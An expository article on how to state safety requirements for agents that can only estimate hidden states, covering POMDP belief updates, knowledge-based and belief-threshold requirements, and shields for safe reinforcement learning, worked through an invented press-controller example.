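# Safety requirements over states an agent can only estimate

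## Requirements about the world and agents that see it through sensors

A safety requirement is a condition that a machine, program or person must meet to prevent harm. Most safety requirements concern the world. For example, aircraft must stay a certain distance apart, and a mine pump must run when the water is high. The agent that must meet the requirement, meaning whatever chooses the actions, often cannot observe the relevant facts directly. It has to estimate them from sensor readings, and the estimate is sometimes wrong. Engineers, logicians and moral philosophers have all asked what one can reasonably demand of such an agent, mostly without referring to one another's work.

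As an example, a metal-forming press must never start its stroke while a hand is between its dies. A hand is there in 10% of cycles, because an operator is placing or removing a part. A sensor monitors the space and reads either "occupied" or "clear". It reads "occupied" with probability 0.95 if a hand is there and 0.02 if not. The agent is the press's controller, which receives the readings and decides whether to start the stroke. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

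### The press as a decision problem

The *state* is how the relevant part of the world actually is at a moment, whether or not the agent can tell. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors report, which reflects the state imperfectly. The *history* is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. A *run* is one complete course of events, with its states, observations and actions, so a full record of a run shows where the hand was at every stroke. The controller only ever has the history, and its *policy* is a rule for choosing its next action based on that history. "Start after one clear reading" and "take two readings and start only if both are clear" are both policies.

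The standard model of an agent acting on a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) takes the model from operations research, relates it to work in artificial intelligence, and defines it with six parts.

| Part | Meaning | For the press |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states | hand inside; no hand |
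| A | the actions | take a reading; start the stroke; skip the cycle |
| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a leads from state s to s′ | a reading leaves the hand where it is; each new cycle has a hand inside with probability 0.1 |
| R(s, a) | reward for action a in state s | the value of a finished part |
| Ω | the observations | "occupied"; "clear" |
| O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o after action a ends in state s′ | 0.95 and 0.05 with a hand; 0.02 and 0.98 without |

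The last row is the *sensor model*, which papers define slightly differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021), the observation depends only on the state. In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014), each state produces exactly one observation, so observations only sort the states into groups. The press also fits this second definition if the state includes the sensor's current reading, which increases the number of states from two to four.

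### What a reading is worth

The agent's *belief*, written b, is its probability distribution over states given its history. Before any reading the controller's belief gives 0.1 to a hand and 0.9 to no hand. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for any change the action may have made to the state. The factor in front weights each state by how probable the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. In the press example, taking a reading does not move the hand, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged and the rule only requires multiplying each state's old probability by the factor and normalising.

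| Readings | Weight of "hand" | Weight of "no hand" | Probability of a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| one clear | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.564% |
| two clear | 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025 | 0.9 × 0.98² = 0.86436 | 0.029% |
| one occupied | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 84% |
| one of each | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.00475 | 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.01764 | 21% |

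Out of 1,000 cycles, 100 have a hand inside and 900 do not. The sensor reads "clear" in 5 of the 100 and in 882 of the 900, so 5 of the 887 clear readings, or 0.564%, occur with a hand inside. Each clear reading divides the odds of a hand being inside by 19.6 (0.98/0.05), and each occupied reading multiplies them by 47.5 (0.95/0.02).

The figures for two readings assume that the readings are independent given the state, so a miss on one doesn't make a miss on the other more likely. But if a smear of oil on the lens hides the hand in the first reading, it will probably hide it in the second too. In the extreme case where the second reading always repeats the first, the probability of a hand stays at 0.564%.

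The sum in Bayes' rule matters when the state can change between observations. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and the robot stays put if the end of the row blocks its move. After it moves east once without seeing the goal, its belief over the four cells is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second such move, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The belief changes substantially even though the robot has seen only identical cells, because the update accounts for the robot's actions.

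Kaelbling and colleagues call a correctly computed belief a sufficient statistic, because once the agent has it, further data about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state. The press controller can therefore store one number and discard its old readings. If it stored only the most probable state, it could not distinguish one "occupied" and one "clear" reading (a 21% probability of a hand) from two "clear" readings (0.029%), since "no hand" is the likelier state in both cases.

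The *belief support* is the set of states to which the belief assigns a probability above zero. For this press the support never shrinks, because the probability of a hand after n clear readings is 1/(1 + 9 × 19.6ⁿ), which falls quickly but never reaches zero.

The discussion so far treats the sensor model as given, but its probabilities have to be measured. Suppose the 5% miss rate comes from 200 trials with an artificial hand inside, and that the sensor missed the hand in ten of them. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) put a confidence interval around each probability in the sensor model. For ten misses in 200, a 95% interval of the type they use runs from about 2.4% to 9%. The probability of a hand after one clear reading is 0.27% if the miss rate is 2.4%, and 1.01% if it is 9%. The controller therefore has a set of beliefs that fit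 the same history.

The controller can be uncertain about the state (whether a hand is inside now) and about the sensor model (how often the sensor misses a hand). Another reading reduces uncertainty about the state, but reducing uncertainty about the sensor model takes more trials in which somebody knows whether a hand is inside. A belief of 0.564% reflects only the uncertainty about the state.

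### Meeting the requirement and checking it

"Never start while a hand is inside" is a *state requirement*, a condition on the true states of a run. (Strictly, it pairs a state with an action, but Wang and colleagues point out that one can always include the action in the state.) Chatterjee and colleagues treat such a requirement as a set of allowed paths through the states, and a run meets the requirement if its path is in the set. The definition does not involve the agent's belief or policy.

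This has consequences that can look odd. A controller that waits for two clear readings before every stroke still violates the requirement in one cycle out of 4,000, when a hand is inside and the sensor misses it twice (0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025), even though the controller has done everything one could ask of it. A controller that starts the press straight after an "occupied" reading satisfies the requirement in 18 of every 113 such cycles, because the reading was a false alarm. If somebody unplugs the sensor and lets the press run on its own, nine out of ten strokes will be harmless.

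A state requirement is a standard that depends on the actual circumstances, not on what the agent believes about them. Philosophers now mostly call the first kind of standard objective rightness and the second subjective rightness. *Subjective Rightness* (Smith, 2010) illustrates the difference with two security guards in a burning tower, who both believe that the lifts are about to fail. Tom sends the office workers down the stairs, which take too long, and everyone dies, though the lifts would have got them out. Joan sends one firm's staff into the lifts because her ex-husband works there, and they all survive. Tom's choice was subjectively right but objectively wrong, and the reverse is true of Joan's.

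A run can meet the requirement even if nobody can check that it does. *Distribution Temporal Logic* (2013), a report on a formal language for specifying the behaviour of systems with hidden states, observes that one can verify a formula about hidden states only up to a probability. The language it proposes therefore includes statements about beliefs as well as statements about states. At the moment of decision, the controller can use its own history to evaluate exactly whether "the probability that a hand is inside is at most 1%" is true, but it cannot do the same for "no hand is inside".

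Whether a requirement can be checked also depends on who checks it and when. An injured operator knows that the press violated the requirement. *Mechanical power presses*, a standard from the US federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, then requires the employer to report the injury within 30 days. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that a robot may learn it is in a dead end from the resulting crash. A press stroke similarly shows whether the requirement was violated, but too late to help decide whether to start the stroke.

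### Why a rule for action needs other terms

No controller can carry out the rule "start if there is no hand inside, and otherwise wait" when it can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose two runs begin with the same clear reading, but only one has a hand inside. The rule requires the controller to wait in that run and start in the other. As Chatterjee and colleagues define it, a policy for a POMDP must treat two histories alike if their observations and actions are the same. The two runs have the same history but require different actions, so the rule is not a policy.

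Software engineers reached the same point through practical work. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a requirement, which concerns only the environment, from a specification, which describes what the machine does where it meets the environment. In their example, the owner of a zoo turnstile wants entries never to exceed payments. The controlling computer gets a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it gets no signal when somebody enters. The programmer therefore has to restate the rule without mentioning entries, which is possible because every entry follows a push and nobody can push a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave say that for a requirement to serve as a specification, it must mention only things the machine has access to, constrain only things the machine controls, and refer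 only to what has already happened. The press requirement fails the first condition because it mentions something the machine has no access to.

Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, call this failure "lack of monitorability", one of five reasons why an agent may be unable to realise a goal. Their example is an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't observe that condition directly, so they first replace "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning", then replace "wheels turning" with "pulses from a wheel sensor". Each step assumes that the two conditions always occur together. They note that the first assumption is too strong, because the wheels may not turn when a plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

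A pump controller that gets no signal about the water level can still guarantee that the pump is on whenever the water is high, by leaving it on permanently. Letier and van Lamsweerde do not count this as realising the goal, because the agent would be more restrictive than the goal requires. Similarly, a press that never starts is certain to meet the state requirement without any sensor, but it would be useless.

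Real press regulation has the same structure. The OSHA standard first requires a safety device to prevent or stop the stroke if the operator's hands are in the "point of operation", where the dies close. For presence-sensing devices, it then restates this requirement in terms of a hand in the device's sensing field during the downstroke. Physical conditions connect the two versions. The field must be farther from the dies than a hand moving at a fixed speed of 63 inches per second would travel in the time the press takes to stop. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds thus needs more than 12.6 inches. Guards must also cover every way in that the field leaves open. Even the second version concerns where a hand is, and these conditions don't cover the step from a hand in the field to a signal from the device.

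That kind of step loses nothing in the turnstile example, because the link between a push and an entry always holds. In the press example, the link between a hand and a reading is known to fail one time in twenty. Substituting "the sensor reads occupied" for "a hand is inside" therefore gives a rule that the controller can follow but that does not guarantee the original requirement. Any replacement must specify how to handle the remaining chance that a hand is inside.

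Smith makes the corresponding point about people. A third guard, Pete, thinks the lifts have an 80% chance of failing and the stairs a 50% chance of being too slow. His moral code requires him to save the lives of the people in the building, but he cannot follow it because he cannot tell which route would save them. Smith argues that "take the route with the better chance" is already a different principle, one of subjective rightness, and that we are so used to the switch that we often fail to notice it. For the press, "Start only if a hand is very unlikely" is likewise a new rule, which somebody has to choose from several possible ones. Sepielli (2012), in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, distinguishes several subjective senses of "ought", relative to the agent's beliefs, to its evidence or to objective probabilities. He also warns against the simplest candidate, which is to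 do whatever is most likely to be objectively best. On one "occupied" and one "clear" reading, that rule would mean starting the press with a 21% chance of a hand inside.

Some philosophers would drop the objective standard and keep only the subjective one. Smith calls them "Remodeling" theorists, and their main reason is that agents can use only standards within their reach. Muñoz and Spencer don't go that far, but they argue against the intuition that the objective "ought" is the more authoritative guide whenever we know what it requires. They start from the Miners case, in which an agent subjectively ought to do something it knows to be objectively wrong. In the usual version, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. The rescuer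 should block neither, although that is certainly not the best option. This seems right as an account of guidance, but there is a good reason to keep the objective version of a safety requirement. If a press's designer overrated its sensor, the press could satisfy a belief-based rule in every cycle while injuries accumulated, and those injuries would count as failures only under the state requirement.

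The literature offers three main ways to restate the requirement.

- The agent must know that the condition holds: the press may start only if no hand is inside in any situation that the controller cannot tell apart from the actual one.
- The agent's belief must pass a threshold: the press may start only if the controller's belief gives a hand a probability of at most, say, 1%.
- The probability of an actual violation must stay below a bound: the policy must be one under which, as reckoned before the run starts, the press is unlikely enough ever to start on a hand.

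*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (2018) uses the threshold form, counting a belief as safe if the total probability of the unsafe states is below a set limit. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### Constraint or objective

Whichever wording a designer picks, the requirement can serve as a constraint, in which case the designer looks for the most productive policy that satisfies it, or as an objective to maximise. Wang and colleagues do both in the same paper. Their main problem is to maximise expected reward while the sequence of beliefs satisfies a safety formula. In solving it, they also define a value function that gives the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula.

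A controller that only maximises the probability of meeting the state requirement will never start the press. An objective therefore normally weighs the value of production against a penalty for injury. Suppose a finished part has a value of 1 and a crushed hand carries a penalty of 100. Starting is then worthwhile when the probability that a hand is in the press is below 1%, which in a single cycle is the same condition as a 1% threshold on belief. The two conditions differ if the value of the part changes. If a rush order raises it to 90, the maximising controller will start even after an "occupied" reading, because the expected penalty for injury is 84. Under the belief constraint, the value of the part does not affect when the controller may start.

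An agent that maximises reward in a POMDP computes its expected reward from its belief, which is all it knows about the state. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, as if the agent were "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They defend it by arguing that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world and of its observations, so the probabilities in the belief are the true ones and the expected reward is the true expected reward. This defence is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct.

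## Requiring the agent to know that the condition holds

The strictest way to rewrite a state requirement is to let the agent act only when it knows that the condition holds. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, defines "knows" so that the word applies to a press controller as well as to a person.

### What a controller can know

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) sets out the runs-and-systems model, the usual way to define knowledge for machines. At each moment, every agent has a *local state*, the information it can use to choose its actions. For the press controller, this is its history. A *system*, written R, is a set of runs, and a *point* is a time in a particular run. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. The agent knows a fact φ at a point, written Kφ, if φ is true at every point in R that it cannot distinguish from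 that one.

After one clear reading, the controller does not know that the space is empty, because a hand is inside at some of the points in R with exactly that history.

Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. An agent also knows what it knows and what it doesn't know, because both depend only on its local state. An agent needs no mind to know something in this sense, and it doesn't need to compute anything. Moses gives the example of a bedside lamp's switch, which knows in the "off" position that the lamp is not lit. If R contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out, the switch does not know in the "on" position that the lamp is lit.

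As the lamp shows, knowledge depends on which runs R contains. Moses also describes a run in which Alice sends Bob a message that arrives one step later. Alice knows at that moment that Bob has it if every message in R takes exactly one step, but not if messages get lost in some runs in R, even though the run is the same. The rule that whatever an agent knows is true therefore only covers the runs in R. If the press's designer leaves out every run in which the sensor misses a hand, the controller "knows" after one clear reading that the space is empty, and is wrong roughly one time in 177.

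R also depends on the agents' policies. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a row each hold a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest. It holds 75, and its neighbour sends it the number 100. If each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the end agent now knows that 100 is the largest. If the neighbour reports only its own number, the end agent does not know this.

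### The knowledge of preconditions principle

Moses shows that the original press requirement imposes a condition on the agent's knowledge, even though it doesn't mention knowledge. A fact ψ is a *necessary condition* for an action in R if ψ is true at every point where the agent takes the action. An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent takes it. Given these definitions, the knowledge of preconditions principle is a theorem, which states that if ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then so is Kψ.

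The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that the agent takes the action at some point without knowing ψ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, R contains another point where the agent has the same local state and ψ is false.
3. The action is conscious, so the agent takes it at that other point too.
4. The agent therefore takes the action at a point where ψ is false, which means that ψ was not a necessary condition after all.

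Moses illustrates the theorem with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it turns Alice away, although she has enough money. The bank's rule doesn't mention what the machine knows, but a machine that paid Alice while disconnected would also pay a customer with an empty account.

The converse also holds, because whatever an agent knows is true. So for a controller whose history determines its actions, "no run in R violates the state requirement" is equivalent to "the controller starts the press only when it knows that no hand is inside." A designer who requires that the press never start on a hand, in any run the model allows, is therefore also requiring the controller to know that no hand is inside whenever it starts the press.

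The theorem applies only if ψ holds without exception. If a bank tolerates one bad payment in 10,000, a full account is not a necessary condition for paying, so the theorem implies nothing about what the machine must know. That case needs a probabilistic version of the principle.

The action must also be conscious, and it isn't if the agent randomises. Suppose the controller tosses a coin after each clear reading and starts the press on heads. If R contained only runs in which the coin lands tails whenever a hand is inside, the press would never start on a hand, yet the controller would never know that the space was empty. The principle fails in this system, but only because heads guarantees that no hand is inside. If the coin is independent of the hand, R also contains runs with a hand inside and a coin showing heads, and the press violates the requirement in those runs. If the result of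 the toss is instead treated as part of the local state, the action is conscious again and the theorem applies, but an independent toss gives the controller no information about the hand.

Randomising therefore doesn't get around the requirement. With the coin, the press starts on a hand in 0.25% of cycles instead of 0.5%, but it also makes half as many parts, so the risk per stroke is still 0.564%. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives the general result for games in which a player cannot see the full state. If a randomised strategy is certain to win, so is the deterministic strategy that always picks one of the moves the randomised one might have made. The paper adds that, for safety objectives, being certain to win is equivalent to winning with probability 1.

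Moses points out that the theorem does not cover asynchronous systems, where an agent is not guaranteed a turn to act. He mentions variants for those systems and for nondeterministic policies, but leaves the details to another paper.

### Finding where safety can last

According to Moses, a designer has to make sure both that the agent gets the knowledge it needs and that it detects when it has it. In a POMDP, the agent can do the second by tracking its belief support, the set of states that are still possible. If the support is B and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support is

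B′ = { s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0, and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B }

The agent updates the support, the set of states it considers possible, by finding every state that could come next and removing those that could not have produced the observation. It knows a fact about the current state if the fact holds in every state in the support. The update depends only on which probabilities are zero.

An agent that knows only that its next action is harmless can still end up in a position with no harmless actions left. In Refuel, a standard test problem in this field, a rover must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power, using noisy information about its position and battery. A step that hits nothing may still leave the rover too far from a charging station.

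The problem can be treated as a game whose positions are supports. The agent chooses an action, the environment picks any observation that could follow, and the two together determine the next support. The agent always knows its support, so this is a game of perfect information, like chess. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove that the agent has a strategy that is certain to win the original game exactly when it has one in the game over supports. Their theorem covers objectives stated in terms of observations, but the press requirement is not stated that way. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, handle hidden bad states by counting a support as bad if it contains at least one of them.

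The agent can keep to a safety requirement forever from some supports, and a simple procedure finds them all.

1. Start with every support that contains no bad state.
2. Remove any support where each available action could lead, after some possible observation, to a support that is no longer on the list.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The agent can stay among the remaining supports indefinitely, because each one has an action that is certain to lead to a remaining support. No strategy can rule out a violation from a support that the procedure removed. Junges and colleagues use the term *winning region* for a set of supports from which the agent can guarantee its objective. If a support is in the largest such region, so is every smaller support inside it, because the same strategy still works when fewer states are possible.

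The difficulty is that a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is about a million for 20 states and a quadrillion for 50. Deciding whether an agent can avoid the bad states and also reach a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so the problem can be solved in exponential time, but no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states. For requirements written in a general temporal logic, which can also cover tasks such as visiting several places in order, Chatterjee and colleagues report that the corresponding question is undecidable unless the agent is restricted to finite memory.

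Practical cases are often easier. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the running time to exponential in only the size of the largest support that can occur. Junges and colleagues avoid listing the supports. They use a constraint solver to find very simple policies, add the supports from which those policies win to a winning region, and let later policies switch to ones already found. This may miss part of the largest winning region, but every support it finds is winning, and the method works on models with billions of supports.

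### Shields

A *shield* is a component that blocks actions it cannot certify as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses winning regions to build shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Without a shield, such an agent would find out that an action is harmful only by taking it. After each observation, an estimator updates the support. The shield then allows an action only if every support that could follow is in the winning region, and the agent picks freely among the allowed actions. In one example, an agent tries to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. At one point the shield blocks the moves south and east because the robot might be there, and the agent scans the grid instead, which shrinks the support.

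Any policy that keeps to the allowed actions is certain to avoid the bad states, and in tests on six simulated grid worlds the shielded agents never entered one. A shield has to block disallowed actions completely, not just make them rare. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves this for reaching a goal, showing that a strategy loses its guarantee if it plays a disallowed action with any positive probability.

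To build a shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, which only makes the shield more cautious, but it must not omit any that do. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must include exactly the possible transitions, because otherwise the shield might rely on a route that does not exist. Even then, the shield doesn't push the agent towards the goal, so the agent is sure to reach it eventually only if it keeps trying all the allowed actions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of winning region for agents that plan while they act.

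Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, make shields easier to compute by splitting the model into pieces, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each piece also includes the states just across its border, where its model stops. They compute a shield for each piece, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. They prove that this keeps the agent out of all bad states if the pieces cover every state and every starting point, because any state the agent could enter next belongs to a piece whose shield has already checked it. The theorem does not guarantee that every shield will allow the same action, so the agent may have no allowed action.

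| Environment | States in whole model | Time for one shield | States in a piece | Time for all pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
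| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Splitting clearly helps on the larger grids, but these numbers do not appear to support the abstract's claim that it handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger". In the three environments above, the largest model solved in pieces has between 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest solved whole. The paper gives no state count for the biggest grid in a fourth environment, Evade. Agents with the combined shields committed no violations. They reached their goal in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached it in 95% of runs after training. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the pieces by hand and suggest automating that step in future work.

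### Two hard cases

The press is a very small POMDP. Under this method, the controller may never start it, because "hand inside" never leaves the support. The controller may take readings and skip cycles indefinitely. If the designer also requires the press to eventually make a part, no policy meets both requirements.

The controller still could not start the press if the sensor missed one hand in a billion, but it could start after a single clear reading if the sensor never missed. The knowledge requirement therefore depends entirely on which failures the designer includes in the model, not on how reliable the sensor is. An engineer might surround the dies with a locking gate and leave out of the model every run in which a hand is inside while the gate is locked. A controller that detects the lock would then know that the space is empty. This is a sensible way to build a press, but real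 locks occasionally fail, so the controller's knowledge is reliable only to the extent that those failures can safely be ignored.

Moses applies the principle to a legal system that must jail only guilty people, and concludes that the judge must know that the defendant committed the crime. Taken literally, this would prevent a court from jailing anyone if its evidence always left some possibility of innocence. Actual courts accept proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they have given up the requirement that no innocent person ever be jailed.

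In the other hard case, two states look the same but need opposite actions. Junges and colleagues use a small maze with three corridors that look identical from inside. The middle one leads south to the goal, and the outer two lead south to traps. An agent that chooses its moves only from what it currently sees cannot solve the maze, because it would have to go north in the outer corridors and south in the middle one. An agent with memory can go north, where the junctions look different from one another, work out where it is, then walk to the middle corridor and go south.

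The knowledge requirement causes the most trouble when the agent cannot gather more information before acting. Suppose that action a is safe in one state and fatal in the other, and that action b is the reverse. If both states are in the support of the agent's belief, either action might be fatal, so a shield would block both. The requirement then gives no guidance, even if one state has a probability of 99% and the choice is obvious.

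In the Miners case, what the knowledge version permits depends on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement is that no miner drowns, the rescuer does not know of any option that meets it, so all three are forbidden. If the requirement is that at most one miner drowns, the rescuer knows only that blocking neither shaft meets it, so that is the only permitted option, which is the answer most people find right.

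Randomising can help when an agent can't tell states apart, but only if it can try again after a wrong guess. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues describe a game in which an opponent secretly picks one of two identical-looking states and the player must choose the matching move to reach the goal. An opponent who can predict the player's moves can always stop a deterministic player from winning. A player who tosses a coin has an even chance on every attempt and can try again after a wrong guess, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. The agent can't try again when a wrong guess is itself the violation, as with the press.

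### Belief that may be false

Some logicians replace knowledge with belief, which here does not mean the probability distribution described earlier. In these *doxastic* logics, an agent believes a fact if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the actual world need not be one of them. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes a framework with both knowledge and belief, in which an agent believes everything it knows and knows what it believes, but can believe something false. A rule that lets the press start when the controller believes the space is empty is therefore easier to satisfy than the knowledge version, but does not by itself guarantee the state requirement.

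Something must then connect belief to the facts, and *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) shows how a proof can make that connection explicit. The work was motivated by three air accidents in which faulty sensors misled the pilots and 574 people died. It extends an existing logic for machines whose software makes decisions while their physical state changes continuously. In the new logic, d4L, a plane's true altitude and the altitude the pilot perceives are separate variables. Flying changes only the true altitude, while a "learning" operator changes only the perceived one, by updating each world the pilot considers possible.

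In their main example, a plane always climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second, and the pilot reconsiders at least every T seconds. The altimeter is off by at most ε. With altitudes in thousands of feet, the pilot descends only when convinced that the perceived altitude is greater than T + ε. The proof that the plane never hits the ground goes as follows.

1. The pilot believes that the true altitude is at least the perceived altitude minus ε, because of the limit on the error.
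2. When the pilot descends, the pilot also believes that the perceived altitude minus ε is greater than T.
3. The pilot therefore believes that the true altitude is greater than T. This statement no longer mentions perceived altitude, so in d4L believing it is equivalent to its being true.
4. A plane above T that descends at speed 1 for less than T seconds stays above the ground.

If T is one second and ε is 100 feet, the pilot considers every altitude within 100 feet of the true one possible, so the pilot descends only from above 1,200 feet. This uses the two-sided error limit that Martins and colleagues give for noisy sensors, but their worked proof limits the error only from above. Every lower reading then remains possible, so the pilot is never convinced that it is safe to descend, and the plane stays safe only because it always climbs.

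The plane can descend but the press can never start, because the altimeter's error stays within ε in every run of the model, while the hand detector's error has no such limit. The proof now relies on the assumption that the error stays within ε, where before it relied on the fact that whatever an agent knows is true. If the altimeter fails and the error exceeds ε, the proof no longer applies. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may then be unable to make informed decisions and may have to resort to very cautious actions, such as stopping a car or flying straight and level.

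They also admit that engineers could prove this example safe in the older logic by treating the perceived altitude as an ordinary variable. They argue that this translation gets harder when a controller acts on what it merely considers possible, and that it fails for statements that some course of events leads to a good outcome. The main advantage of the new logic is that the proof shows where it relies on the pilot's beliefs and where on the facts. The logic is limited in that agents can have beliefs about the physical world but not about each other's beliefs, and can learn only in discrete steps.

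A real system may not have one coherent set of beliefs. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) points out that several components may together determine what an autonomous system believes, and that there may be nothing to ensure that those beliefs are rational.

Doxastic belief is also all or nothing. If the press controller considers it possible that the sensor has missed a hand, it can never start the press. If it ignores that possibility, it starts the press after one clear reading, with a hand inside 0.564% of the time.

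## Writing the requirement over the agent's belief

A designer can avoid both extremes by stating the largest acceptable chance of a hand. A *belief requirement* is a condition on the agent's belief at each step, or on that belief and the action the agent then takes, such as "Start only if the probability of a hand is at most 1%."

### A condition the agent can always check

*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* gives the basic form. The designer lists the unsafe states and picks a limit λ, and the belief must satisfy this at every step t:

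Σ bₜ(s) ≤ λ, summed over the unsafe states s

The paper introduces this as a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the formula separately limits the probability that the agent's belief assigns to unsafe states at each step. Over a long run, the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once can be much larger than that limit, even if every step meets it.

The unsafe state has to be "stroke under way with a hand inside", which makes the 1% limit apply to the belief at the moment the stroke starts. If the unsafe state were just "hand inside", the controller would breach the limit before doing anything, because every press cycle begins with a 10% probability that a hand is inside.

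The agent can always compute its own belief, so one can treat beliefs as the states of a new decision process, the *belief MDP*, in which nothing is hidden. This process has infinitely many states, since even for the two-state press, each number between 0 and 1 is a different belief. But the requirement now refers only to things the machine has access to, as Jackson and Zave demand of a specification. An inspector with the controller's log and the same sensor model can also repeat the check later and must get the same answer.

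The table shows what different thresholds mean for the press if the controller skips the cycle after any "occupied" reading.

| Threshold | Readings needed | Starts per 1,000 cycles | Starts on a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | one clear | 887 | 5 |
| 0.1% | two clear | 865 | 0.25 |
| 0% | no number is enough | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% prevents 19 out of 20 injuries, but it requires a second reading in most cycles and loses about 22 parts per 1,000 cycles. Any threshold from 0.564% to just under 10% has the same effect as 1%, because one clear reading lowers the controller's belief that a hand is present from 10% to 0.564%. If the controller keeps reading after an "occupied" instead of skipping the cycle, the next three clear readings lower the probability of a hand to 21%, 1.4% and 0.07%, so it needs all three whether the threshold is 1%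 or 0.1%.

The last row is equivalent to the knowledge requirement, because in a model with finitely many states, a belief assigns the unsafe states zero probability exactly when its support contains none of them.

### A temporal logic with beliefs in it

Many requirements involve time as well as a threshold, such as "keep looking until you are sure, then act on the most likely explanation". Temporal logics express these with operators like "next", "until" and "eventually". *Distribution Temporal Logic* applies these operators to two kinds of basic statement. A *state predicate* is true when the actual state belongs to a given set. A *belief predicate* is true when some function of the belief is below zero, so "the probability of a hand is below 1%" becomes b(hand) − 0.01 < 0.

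The function can be anything computable from the belief. One useful choice is *entropy*, which measures how spread out the belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. For the press, it is 0.47 bits before any reading and 0.05 bits after one clear reading. One "occupied" reading raises it to 0.63 bits because the reading conflicts with what the controller expected. After two "occupied" readings, the controller is 99.6% sure that a hand is inside, yet entropy is only 0.04 bits, lower than after a clear reading. An agent can therefore use a limit on entropy to decide when to stop looking, but that limit cannot replace one on the probability of harm.

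The paper's own example has three coins that land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. An agent flips one of them repeatedly and must say which it is. The rule is to choose the most likely coin once the entropy falls below a limit h:

(H(b) < h) ⇒ for each coin i: (b(j) < b(i) for every other coin j) ⇒ next, the agent has chosen i

The first two conditions are about the belief and the last is about the state, which here includes the agent's choice. Suppose the three coins start out equally likely and h is 0.8 bits. Three tails in a row lower the entropy from 1.58 bits to 0.94, and a fourth lowers it to 0.72, so the agent must then choose the coin that favours tails.

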